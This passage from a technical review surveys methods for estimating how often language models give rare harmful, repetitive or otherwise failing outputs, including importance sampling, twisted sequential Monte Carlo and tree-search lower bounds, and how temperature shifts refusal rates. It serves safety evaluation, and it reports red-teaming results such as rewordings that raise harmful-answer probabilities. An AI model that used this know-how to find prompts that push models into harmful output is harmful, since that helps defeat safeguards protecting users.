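2. Use a fixed formula to turn them into one point for each position in the prompt. The points lie in the space in which a second, openly available model represents its tokens.
3. Choose the token nearest to each point and join the tokens into a prompt.

A small change to the numbers changes only some of the tokens, or none. Splitting can therefore operate on the numbers, while the model under test receives only ordinary text.

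The severity score was either the length of the answer or how repetitive it was. The repetition score is 1 minus the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are distinct. If half of the sequences of each length are distinct, the score is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. A prompt that causes long and repetitive answers can waste a company's computing resources.

For example, if a tenth of the samples pass each of two levels and 30 of 100 samples then reach the failure threshold, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models on both scores, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length only. They report that RareTrap found severe behaviour in every model and could estimate its probability with as few as 200 outputs. Using so few outputs limits the precision. If 10 of 100 samples pass a level, that share alone has a relative standard error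 of about 30%, even if the samples are independent.

The estimates apply only to the prompts that RareTrap generates. The procedure does not ensure that the tokens form sensible sentences, and the choice of second model affects which prompts are likely. Eshra and colleagues found that the estimates varied substantially with this choice, and they say the results should not be read as failure rates in real use. The estimates are meant for comparing models on the same distribution of prompts.

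RareTrap also assumes that each prompt always gives the same answer, so it uses greedy decoding. On a hosted service, where greedy outputs can vary between runs, a prompt near a threshold might pass it in one run and miss it in the next. The method depends on a score that rises gradually, as length does, since an answer of 2,000 tokens is a step towards one of 4,000. If the failure is a forbidden string that appears in otherwise normal answers, all the answers without it get the same score. Splitting then has no intermediate levels to use and is no more efficient than plain sampling.

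## Estimating rare failures among the outputs to one prompt

With greedy decoding, only the choice of prompt is random. Most users receive sampled outputs, however, so a prompt that has produced thousands of harmless answers may still produce a harmful one. Since 2024, researchers have also looked for ways to measure a single prompt's failure probability with fewer outputs than plain sampling needs.

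### Weights that multiply

Importance sampling works for outputs much as it does for prompts. The tester draws outputs from a proposal, typically a modified copy of the model that fails more often, and reweights the failures. The probability of an output is a product over its tokens, so its weight is also a product:

$$w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{q(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}.$$

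Here $p$ is the original model and $q$ is the proposal. The original model's probabilities must reflect the decoding setting being tested. Yang and colleagues point out that a weight can become extreme if the two models differ greatly on one token or modestly on many.

The effective sample size measures how uneven the weights are:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

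The effective sample size of 100 equally weighted outputs is 100. If one output has 100 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size is 3.9, because that output largely determines the average.

Suppose that two tokens are possible at every step and the proposal gives each a probability of 0.5. If the original model gives them 0.55 and 0.45, each step multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9. In the long run, the effective sample size is the following share of the number of draws:

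| Original probabilities | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 46% | 0.04% |

In the bottom right case, 10,000 draws give about as much information as four. Importance sampling therefore gets harder as answers get longer, even if the proposal stays equally close to the model at each step.

Only failing outputs count towards the estimate, so what matters most is how even the weights are among the failures. The best possible proposal produces nothing but failures and makes each of them more likely by the same factor. Yang and colleagues split the squared relative standard error of the estimate into two parts:

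$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of draws and $r$ is the share of the proposal's outputs that fail. The term $\chi^2$ is zero if all failures have the same weight and grows as the weights become more uneven. With 1,000 draws, half of them failures, the relative standard error is 3.2% if the weights are equal. If the effective sample size among the failures is only a tenth of their number, $\chi^2$ is 9 and the error is 14%. A proposal that fails more often can thus be worse than one that fails less often.

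### When the proposal misses half of the failures

As in the earlier example of short and long prompts, an estimate is usually too low if the proposal rarely produces one kind of failure. The effective sample size doesn't show this. Suppose a prompt has a failure probability of 0.0001. Half of the failures are harmful from the start, and the other half begin with a refusal and then turn harmful. The proposal produces the first kind in half of its outputs and the second kind in one output per million, so failures of the second kind have an average weight of 0.00005/0.000001 = 50.

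A test of 1,000 draws will contain about 500 failures of the first kind and has only a 0.1% chance of containing any of the second. The estimate is therefore almost always close to 0.00005, half the true value. If the observed weights are all equal, the effective sample size is at its maximum, and the calculated relative standard error is 3%. Repeating the test gives nearly the same estimate unless the new draws include a failure of the second kind, in which case the estimate is about 500 times the true value.

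Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effective sample size of the observed outputs can't show that the proposal covers failures nobody has observed. Drawing a tenth of the outputs from the original model would cap every weight at 10 and so prevent the extreme overestimates, but the missing kind of failure would still appear in only 0.6% of tests. Comparing two proposals built in different ways may reveal a gap in coverage, unless both miss the same failures.

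### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

A proposal can also be corrected while the outputs are still being written. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) grow many partial outputs in parallel and concentrate on the promising ones. A learned function, the twist, estimates the future value of each partial output. If the only aim is to find failures, the ideal twist is the probability that the partial output will end in a failure. In the simplest version, the software repeats three steps:

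1. Extend each partial output by one token from the original model.
2. Give it a weight equal to its new twist divided by its previous one.
3. Draw a new population of copies in proportion to the weights.

The initial twist is 1, and a complete output has a twist of 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure probability is the product of each step's average weight.

The customer-service assistant from the earlier example produces two-token outputs and fails if deny_request appears in either position. The ideal twist is 1 after deny_request, 0.010 after lookup_order, 0.002 after escalate_case and 0.005 after ask_clarify. The average of these values, weighted by how often the model picks each first token, is the failure probability, 0.026. After resampling, 72% of the copies start with deny_request and 24% with lookup_order. The weights at the second step average 1, so the product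 of the two steps' average weights remains 0.026.

The twist doesn't have to be accurate. If it is 0.001 after lookup_order, ten times too low, the first average falls to 0.021. But the failures that follow lookup_order then have ten times the weight at the second step, where the average rises to 1.28, and the product is again 0.026. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on twisted methods for rare events, notes that any positive twist keeps the estimate unbiased. A classifier that predicts the event can therefore serve as a twist even if its probabilities are inaccurate, whereas using it directly would give a biased estimate without an error bar.

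A poor twist still makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the share of copies that start with lookup_order falls from 24% to 3%, so a small population might contain none of the failures that begin this way. The estimate would then usually be too low, for the same reason as with an ordinary proposal.

Learning a good twist is difficult when failures are rare. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes Zhao and colleagues' training method as contrastive, meaning it compares positive samples from the target distribution with negative samples from the current twisted model. If the only information about an output is whether it failed, the positive samples have to be failures. Yang and colleagues object that finding enough of them is itself a rare-event problem.

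### Choosing a proposal from a small family

Angell and colleagues generated more than 3 million outputs per model in their plain-sampling experiment on the StrongREJECT requests. To avoid needing so many, they use importance sampling with a modified copy of the model as the proposal distribution.

Three settings determine the proposal: the strength of the modification, the proportion in which the modified and original probabilities are mixed at each token, and the switching point after which the original model generates the rest of the answer. After the switch, every token ratio is exactly 1, so the weight depends only on the tokens before it. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, switching after 20 of 200 tokens would raise the effective sample size from 14% to 82% of the draws.

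To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method. They draw outputs from a random assortment of proposals, keep the failures, and weight each failure by how much more or less likely it is under the original model. They then choose the settings that give these failures the highest weighted average log-probability. Suppose that one kind of failure accounts for 75% of the failure probability and another for 25%, and that two proposals produce them at these rates:

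| | First kind | Second kind | Weighted average of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 0.6 | 0.001 | −2.11 |
| Proposal B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.48 |

Proposal A produces failures more often, but the method picks B because A almost never produces the second kind. This works only if the initial draws include both kinds, because a failure missing from those draws can't affect the choice.

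Angell and colleagues used 10% of the StrongREJECT requests to select one proposal per model, then applied it to all the requests. They report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, so 500 outputs could estimate a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000. They also tested two other failures, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (invented facts), with 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater when failures were rarer.

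The reference values limit how much these comparisons can show. Each is the share of failures in 10,000 plain samples, so the smallest value above zero is 0.0001, from a single failure. Even ten failures give a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also left out requests with no failures in the reference sample, which biases the low reference values upward. For example, a request with a true failure probability of 0.0001 has an average reference value of 0.00016 when it is included. The method's accuracy is therefore uncertain near the bottom of the range.

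Some of the published estimates are far below that range. For one request, the estimated failure probability of Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², and nothing in the experiment can confirm or refute it. The estimate covers only the failures that the proposal found, and it could have missed a much more probable group. Among 25 rewordings of that request, the highest estimate was 0.0015. For another request, rewording raised the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produce harmful answers, but it can't confirm the low estimates for the original requests.

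A judge's false alarms can be particularly damaging in importance sampling. An answer has a weight of 1 if the original model and the proposal are equally likely to produce it. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer with that weight among 1,000 draws, the estimate rises by 0.001. If the true failure probability is 0.0001, that increase is ten times the true value.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict how often the worst prompt in a new set would fail. If a share $F(\tau)$ of prompts have a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. Predictions from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests agreed well with results from the other 70%. But the split was random and each original request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request in the second group also had versions in the first, which made this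 an easier test than predicting failures on entirely new requests.

The experiments covered single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to reasoning models, but the weight would then include every token of the reasoning, which can be much longer than the answer.

### Using a graded score

A score for how close an output comes to failing can replace examples of failures when training the twist. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC, a method that Liu and colleagues published the same year. The method trains the twist towards outputs with progressively higher scores from a classifier. As in multilevel splitting, outputs that pass one level provide the examples for the next, so training can begin before anyone has seen a failure. The method requires a score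 with useful intermediate values.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* also uses a graded score, but without training. The method makes random changes to an output and accepts or rejects them so that high scores become more common, then corrects for this preference. The experiments measured properties such as readability in a small model that writes children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it was accurate for moderately common ones but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They suggest that small local changes rarely lead from one isolated group of failures to another.

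*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) presents another method meant to avoid training, and it doesn't change the model's rule for generating tokens. Methods of this type copy some partial outputs and merge others, adjusting the weights to keep their total constant.

### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues search a much larger family of proposals by training a copy of the model. The training objective rewards a substitute score that rises as the event becomes more likely, and penalises differences between the copy's token probabilities and the original model's. The software strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls below a target and relaxes it when the sample size is above the target.

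This method needs no examples of the event, but it needs a substitute score that responds smoothly to changes in the model. The score can be broader than the event. For example, if the event requires two conditions, the score can measure only one of them. Draws that meet only that condition are wasted, since they count as zero in the estimate. A score that is too narrow is worse, because training then misses some of the failures and the estimate will usually be too low. Preliminary experiments suggested that the method works with a broad score, although its error grew with the mismatch between the score and the event.

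The main tests estimated the probability that a chosen token appears anywhere in an output, which can be checked. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a relative standard error of 10% by counting appearances would take about 10¹¹ ordinary outputs. Yang and colleagues instead took the probability, at each step of an ordinary output, that the token would appear next, and added these probabilities up until the token first appeared. On average, the sum equals the probability that the token appears in an output, and every output contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears in it.

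For the customer-service assistant, an output that starts with lookup_order contributes 0.019 for the first step and 0.010 for the second. One that starts with deny_request contributes only 0.019, because the token has already appeared by the second step. The average over all outputs is again 0.026. For the rarest events, the reference values had relative standard errors of about 1%, much lower than those of the 10,000-sample references of Angell and colleagues. In practice, the same calculation would also be the better way to estimate a single token's probability, so these events are useful mainly as a test of the general method.

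Yang and colleagues measured error in orders of magnitude and reported its 95th percentile over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. They chose this measure because a few extreme overestimates can dominate the usual mean squared error, and a limited number of repetitions may include none of them.

The table shows how many ten-token outputs were needed to reach that factor-of-ten accuracy with GPT-2 Small. The last column compares total computation, including training the proposal.

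| Event | Probability | Plain sampling | Trained proposal | Plain sampling's computation relative to the trained proposal's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| Three words in a set order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common words in a set order | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |

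For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average saving in computation was more than 800-fold at every accuracy level shown and for outputs of 10, 30 and 50 tokens. In the last row, plain sampling needs about 59 times less computation, because training takes 38,400 outputs regardless of how common the event is.

The savings are much smaller for three words than for one token, mostly because the one-token event is rarer. Plain sampling needs 36 times as many outputs in the first row as in the second, while the amount of training stays roughly the same. The more complex events are still harder for the trained proposal because their words can appear in any order, which gives it more combinations to cover. It needs 12 times as many outputs in the third row as in the first.

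The estimates are also rough. With 128 outputs after training, the 95th percentile error for events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ was 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. This is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻⁶, but not to choose between two similar models. Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion parameters) needed about four times as many outputs as GPT-2 Small (120 million) for the single-token events. Yang and colleagues did not test the method on harmful answers from a modern safety-trained model, for which there may be no good substitute score or reliable reference value.

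### A lower bound that is always valid

A tester can also add up the exact probabilities of failures already found, instead of estimating. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, represent all possible outputs as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The model gives the exact probability of every branch. If a partial output is already a failure that no later text can undo, the branch's whole probability counts toward the failure probability.

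Suppose a search through the customer-service assistant's tree finds two failures: deny_request at the first step, with probability 0.019, and lookup_order followed by deny_request, with probability 0.637 × 0.010. The failure probability is then at least their sum, 0.025. The true value is 0.026, and the difference comes from two branches the search hasn't reached.

The bound is sound, meaning it is certain to be below the true value under the stated decoding setting, whereas a 95% confidence bound can be wrong in 5% of tests. Nazeri and colleagues guide their search by measuring how closely the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful answers. If this measure is a poor guide, the search finds fewer failures and the bound is lower but still valid. The bound can only rise as the search continues.

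They compared the method with plain sampling on four requests, giving each a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. These are the results at temperature 1 with top-k 20:

| Model and request | Sum of failing branches | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 to 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, request A | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, request B | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 0.09 |
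| Llama-3.2-3B, request C | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 0.12 |

The search found failures in every case, while plain sampling found none. But the intervals correspond to only about 11 to 69 complete outputs, so plain sampling had little chance of finding a rare failure. The sums also leave a wide range of possible values for the true failure probability, from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 20 for request A.

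The assumption that later text can't undo a failure holds when the judge is a list of forbidden words, as it was for three of the four requests. It is less certain when the judge evaluates the whole answer, because a model might quote a harmful claim and then refute it. The sum could then exceed the true failure probability. Counting only complete outputs would avoid this but would make the bound much smaller.

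The same approach doesn't give a useful upper bound. To prove that the failure probability is below one in a million, the tester would have to find harmless outputs that together account for more than 99.9999% of the total probability. A partial output that is harmless so far can still turn harmful, so the tester can count only complete outputs, and each has a tiny probability. A million answers as improbable as the 200-token one in the earlier example would together cover only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the total.

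Importance sampling also gives a lower bound on the failure rate but no comparable upper bound. Its estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it is 20 or more times the true rate in at most 5% of tests. Dividing an estimate from fresh draws by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound, even if the proposal misses most of the failures. It can't give a similar upper bound because the estimate doesn't measure failures that the proposal never reaches. Plain sampling does give a 95% upper bound, which is about 3/n when none of n outputs fails.

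### Testing whether proposals cover the failures

Xun and colleagues built PosteriorBench to measure missed failures directly. For each of 20 real user prompts, they drew 50 million outputs of at most 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, or one billion outputs in total. They used simple text patterns to check each output for seven behaviours, such as profanity or a switch to another language. They then chose 21 pairs of a prompt and a behaviour as tasks, in which the behaviour's probability ranged from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

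The billion outputs contain real examples of each behaviour in the proportions the model produces them. A proposal passes if at least 10% of its outputs show the behaviour and each output takes no more than twice the usual compute. Xun and colleagues compare the proposal's examples with the real ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. The forward divergence averages over the real examples and is large if the proposal rarely produces some of them. The reverse divergence averages over the proposal's own examples and is large if the model itself would rarely produce them.

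The forward and reverse divergences can be very different. Suppose a proposal reproduces half of the real examples in the right proportions and never produces the other half. The reverse divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, and a tester who looks only at the proposal's own outputs would see little wrong. The forward divergence would be infinite, but Xun and colleagues cap each example's contribution at 50, which makes it about 24.7.

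No method achieved low divergence with little compute. Methods that don't train a model, including an adapted version of Angell and colleagues' proposals, used little compute but stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs, when their divergences were still high. Fine-tuning on real examples overtook them after about a million runs and kept improving. None of the earlier training methods, including contrastive twist learning, was more efficient than this simple approach. Those earlier methods often failed on the rarest tasks because they found too few examples to learn from.

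In one published comparison, fine-tuning took 3.7 million runs and reached a forward divergence of 3.1, so a typical real example was about 22 times rarer among the proposal's examples than it should have been. Selecting among prompts took only 19,000 runs but had a forward divergence of 25.1. For a tester who wants only one probability, fine-tuning may save no runs over plain sampling. If the failure probability is 1 in 100,000, plain sampling with 3.7 million outputs finds about 37 failures and estimates the probability with a relative standard error of 16%.

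Mixing a proposal with the original model greatly reduced the divergence when it was high, which supports one part of Angell and colleagues' design. The benchmark measures how well a proposal reproduces failures, not the error of the probabilities calculated from it. It also gives methods only a yes-or-no label for each output. Xun and colleagues consider this realistic because most unwanted behaviours either occur or don't, but this restriction excludes Liu and colleagues' method, which needs a graded score. Xun and colleagues also didn't test Yang and colleagues' trained proposals.

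### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Outputs only | About 100 failures for a 10% relative standard error | Standard error known from theory |
| Twisted sampling | Token probabilities | A trained twist, and failures to learn from if labels are yes-or-no | Comparison with real examples, mainly as a way to generate outputs |
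| Multilevel twisted sampling | Token probabilities | A graded score | Error of the estimated probability, in its developers' own tests |
| Selected proposal | Model weights | Example outputs for building the proposal, and failures for tuning it | Plain sampling, down to about 10⁻⁴ |
| Trained proposal | Model weights | A substitute score that responds smoothly to changes in the model | Independent reference values down to 10⁻⁹, for single tokens |
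| Sum of failing branches | Token probabilities and internal states | Example answers to guide the search, and failures that later text can't undo | Certain as a lower bound, but possibly far too low |

Most of these methods require more access than outside testers of a hosted model have. If the service returns only text, the tester can't calculate a weight or the probability of a branch. If it also returns token probabilities, the tester needs them for every token that a proposal might produce, but many services list only the most likely tokens. Outside testers can still use plain sampling, while the company that runs the model has the access needed for all six methods.

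## How accuracy and failure rates change with the decoding setting

Testers often measure a failure rate at one temperature and then rely on it at another. Whether the rate still holds depends on how likely the failure was to begin with. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, one of which is a failure. Temperature raises the odds between them to the power $1/T$:

| Failure probability at T = 1 | Greedy decoding | T = 0.5 | T = 1.5 |
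|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the rare failure about 1,000 times less likely, but it makes a failure more likely when that failure is the model's most probable answer.

The effect of temperature on the average failure rate over many prompts depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose that at temperature 1, some prompts have a failure probability of 0.6 and the rest 0.001. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the average failure rate if fewer than about 1.1% of the prompts are in the first group, and increases it if more are.

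### Complete answers

Real answers have many tokens, so they may not behave like a single choice between two options. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz measured the success probability of complete answers directly in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026). They tested four open models on programming, mathematics and reasoning about what other people believe, typically drawing 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

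Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If the greedy answer was right, the success probability was 1 at temperature 0 and fell as the temperature rose. If the greedy answer was wrong, the success probability started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell. Some questions in the second group were easy, and the model needed only a little randomness to avoid its wrong greedy answer.

Orly and colleagues also measured the range of temperatures at which a question's success probability is at least half its maximum. This range was narrower for harder questions, although it shrank only with the logarithm of the number of attempts needed. The experiment didn't cover harmful answers, but if the same is true of them, rates of rare failures measured at one temperature are less likely to hold at another than rates of common ones.

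For very rare failures, the power $1/T$ can be a good guide even for whole outputs. Nazeri and colleagues repeated their search for failing branches at several temperatures. These are the lower bounds for one request to Phi-4 with top-k 10, next to what one would get by raising the bound at $T = 1$ to the power $1/T$:

| Temperature | Lower bound found | Bound at T = 1 to the power 1/T |
|---|---|---|
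| 1.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.8 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0.6 | 8.4 × 10⁻²³ | 1.8 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.4 | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.8 × 10⁻³⁴ |

The two columns differ by a factor of at most 5, while the bound falls by 20 orders of magnitude. The columns match less closely for other requests, partly because the search can find different branches at different temperatures. For one request to Llama-3.2-3B, the bound was higher at temperature 0.8 than at temperature 1.

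### Accuracy and style

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no statistically significant effect on average accuracy. They gave nine models 100 multiple-choice questions, and each model answered every question ten times at each temperature. A test of GPT-3.5 on 1,000 questions gave a p-value of 0.403, so differences at least as large as those observed would occur about 40% of the time if temperature had no effect. Above $T = 1$, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the 100 questions dropped quickly and reached zero at around 1.6.

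Their statistical test was not very sensitive, however. If temperature had no effect and the test's assumptions held, the p-values for the nine models should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Seven of the nine were above 0.95, which suggests that the test overestimated the noise, probably because it treated the results at each temperature as coming from separate sets of questions, although the models answered the same questions every time. A paired analysis could have detected smaller differences. Most models' accuracy did decline slightly as the temperature rose.

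Results on individual questions also changed with temperature, although the average accuracy stayed about the same. On two of the ten exams that made up the larger test, the p-value was below 0.05. Renze and Guven traced this to greedy decoding, under which the model got each question either always right or always wrong. At higher temperatures, it got many of them right some of the time.

Style also seems to depend little on temperature. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts in English and Czech, then compared the models' continuations with how the human texts actually continued, on scales such as narrative versus non-narrative. They found no systematic difference between $T = 0$ and $T = 1$. They based this on software that grouped the models by style and usually placed the two versions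 of a model close together, not on a statistical test of temperature.

One exception was GPT-3.5 in its text-completion mode, which imitated the English texts very well at $T = 1$ but came second to last at $T = 0$. Some models repeated a single sentence or paragraph indefinitely in Czech at $T = 0$. Milička and colleagues left those cases out, so their comparison excludes the texts on which temperature had the greatest effect.

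Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, tested whether mixture-of-experts models, which Grover calls sparse, are more sensitive to temperature than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Three models solved 240 arithmetic problems, once with greedy decoding and four times at each of three temperatures, without truncation. That makes 9,360 outputs in total. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

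| Model | Greedy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B (sparse, not trained to follow instructions) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (dense, trained to follow instructions) | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (sparse, trained to follow instructions) | 30.4 | 30.1 | 30.4 | 30.3 |

Only OLMoE's accuracy fell, from 14 correct answers out of 240 with greedy decoding to an average of about 9 at $T = 1$. For these problems, the drop is more than three standard errors, because greedy decoding has almost no sampling error. For new problems of the same kind, the drop is only about 1.2 standard errors in an unpaired calculation, so the choice of problems could easily explain it.

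Grover concludes that training to follow instructions matters more than sparsity. Mixtral's stability is some evidence that sparsity alone doesn't make a model sensitive to temperature. The evidence that instruction training matters is weaker, because it comes from a single model without that training, which also differs from the others in size and design. The scoring also counted the first whole number in each output as the answer, and OLMoE almost always wrote additional text, so some of its errors may be due to formatting.

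### Refusals and harmful answers

A model's safety behaviour can become less consistent without becoming more harmful. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

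On average, the five answers to a request differed in label for 7.8% of requests at $T = 0$ and 19.4% at $T = 1$. The increase exceeds sampling error for every model. The smallest, from 12.0% to 18.4% for Qwen3-8B, is more than three standard errors. But the share of answers that fully complied was lowest at $T = 1$, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to be useful. The same pattern could also arise if complying is the model's most likely response to some requests. A model that always complies with such a request at $T = 0$ might comply only 60% of the time at $T = 1$, which would make its answers less consistent but also less often harmful.

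Larsen considers one answer per request enough at $T = 0$, because for Llama-3.1-8B a single answer agreed with the majority of five in 98.7% of cases at that setting, compared with 90.3% at $T = 1$. This shows only that greedy answers resemble each other. The much larger experiment by Angell and colleagues showed that, for the same model, they are not a guide to sampled answers.

Broadwater measured failure rates at different temperatures in two tests. In the first, a calibration run with Gemma 3N E4B, the rate rose from 5.5% at $T = 0$ to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. The 2.1-point difference between $T = 0$ and $T = 1$ exceeds sampling error only with more than about 1,060 independent outputs at each temperature. If the claim is about new prompts, repeated outputs to the same prompts count for less than the same number of independent outputs.

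The second test used 90 other prompts and four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Gemma's failure rate was 19.5% at $T = 0$, so changing the prompts made far more difference than changing the temperature had in the first test. The rates for Gemma, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B changed little with temperature relative to their error bars. But the rate for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, fell from about 8% at $T = 0$ to about 3% at $T = 0.8$.

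If the comparison used 20 outputs per prompt, as planned for $T = 0.8$, this fall is more than six standard errors for these 90 prompts alone. For new prompts, it could be as little as 1.5 standard errors if each prompt either always or never failed at each temperature and its results at the two temperatures were unrelated.

At least 3 of the 5 points of the fall came from fewer incoherent answers, which Broadwater also counted as failures. At $T = 0$, incoherent answers made up 6.1% of all outputs, while harmful answers and those that didn't clearly refuse made up only 1.7%. The fall therefore doesn't mean that GPT-OSS became much better at refusing. Greedy decoding may have produced more incoherent answers because it tends to get stuck in loops.

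For one prompt, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful outputs at $T = 0.7$ and four at $T = 1$. If both tests had the same number of outputs and temperature had no effect, each failure would be equally likely to occur in either test. The chance of all four occurring in the same test would be $2 \times 0.5^4 = 12.5\%$, so this result alone is weak evidence that temperature affects the failure rate.

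Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and counted an answer as a failure if it named any of three tools. With top-k 20, no answers failed at temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but 10% failed at $T = 1$. The published intervals imply about 225 outputs at the four lower temperatures together and about 40 at $T = 1$, so four outputs failed. If temperature had no effect, all four failures would occur at $T = 1$ only about 0.05% of the time. This was the clearest of seven experiments, but multiplying that probability by seven to allow for the selection still leaves it well below 1%.

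For AI agents, the truncation rule can matter as much as the temperature. In the coding experiments by Roush and colleagues, success at $T = 2$ depended almost entirely on the truncation rule, so a success rate reported with only the temperature would be of little use there.

### Reusing samples for another setting

A tester who has outputs from one setting can sometimes estimate the failure rate under another without generating more. This is importance sampling with the old setting as the proposal. To get an output's weight, the tester divides each token's probability under the new setting by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios together. The estimate is the average weight over all outputs, with outputs that don't fail counted as zero.

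Samples drawn at $T = 1$ without truncation can be reused for a truncated setting by weighting each output. An output gets zero weight if the truncation rule would have removed any of its tokens. Otherwise, each step divides its weight by the total probability of the tokens that the rule keeps. In the four-token example, top-p 0.95 keeps tokens with a total probability of 0.97, so each step divides the weight by 0.97.

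Truncated samples can't give the full failure probability without truncation, because the removed tokens never appear in them. They can give the part that comes from failures using only kept tokens. If the kept tokens hold 97% of the probability at every step, this part is the average over all samples of 0.97 multiplied by itself once per token, with non-failing outputs counted as zero. The result is a lower bound on the full failure probability, but it leaves out most long outputs. At 200 tokens, only 0.2% of untruncated outputs would consist entirely of kept tokens.

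Changing the temperature without truncation gives no token a probability of zero, so draws at either temperature can be reweighted to estimate probabilities at the other. This can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. In the two-option example, 100,000 draws at $T = 1$ contain about 100 slips, each with a weight of about 0.001. Reweighting them gives an estimate of the one-in-a-million failure probability at $T = 0.5$ with a relative standard error of 10%. Sampling directly at $T = 0.5$ would take 100 million draws to reach the same precision.

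This advantage disappears quickly in long outputs, because the weights multiply. If every step has the same probabilities as the four-token example, the effective sample size is the following share of the draws at $T = 1$:

| New setting | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.9 | 87% | 24% |
| T = 0.5 | 16% | 0.000001% |
| T = 1.5 | 2% | Almost 0% |
| T = 1, top-k 3 | 98% | 82% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 54% | 0.2% |

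With 10,000 outputs of 200 tokens, a tester could move to $T = 0.9$ and still have the equivalent of about 2,400 outputs. Moving to top-p 0.95 would leave about 23, and moving to $T = 0.5$ would leave nothing useful. Real models' next-token distributions are often more concentrated than the one in this example, which slows the loss, but answers are often much longer than 200 tokens, which increases it.

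The loss is smaller if the beginning of an output determines whether it fails. For example, if a judge's verdict on whether the model has refused depends only on the first 20 tokens, the tester can leave the later tokens out of the weight, because their ratios average 1.

Reweighting also requires token probabilities under both settings. A list of the k most likely tokens at each step is enough for top-k, but a new temperature requires rescaling the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. If the model is open, the tester can get all the probabilities by running the saved outputs through it again. Testers using a hosted model usually have to draw new samples at the new setting, if the provider allows it.

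### What a report has to state

A failure rate is hard to interpret or compare without the following details:

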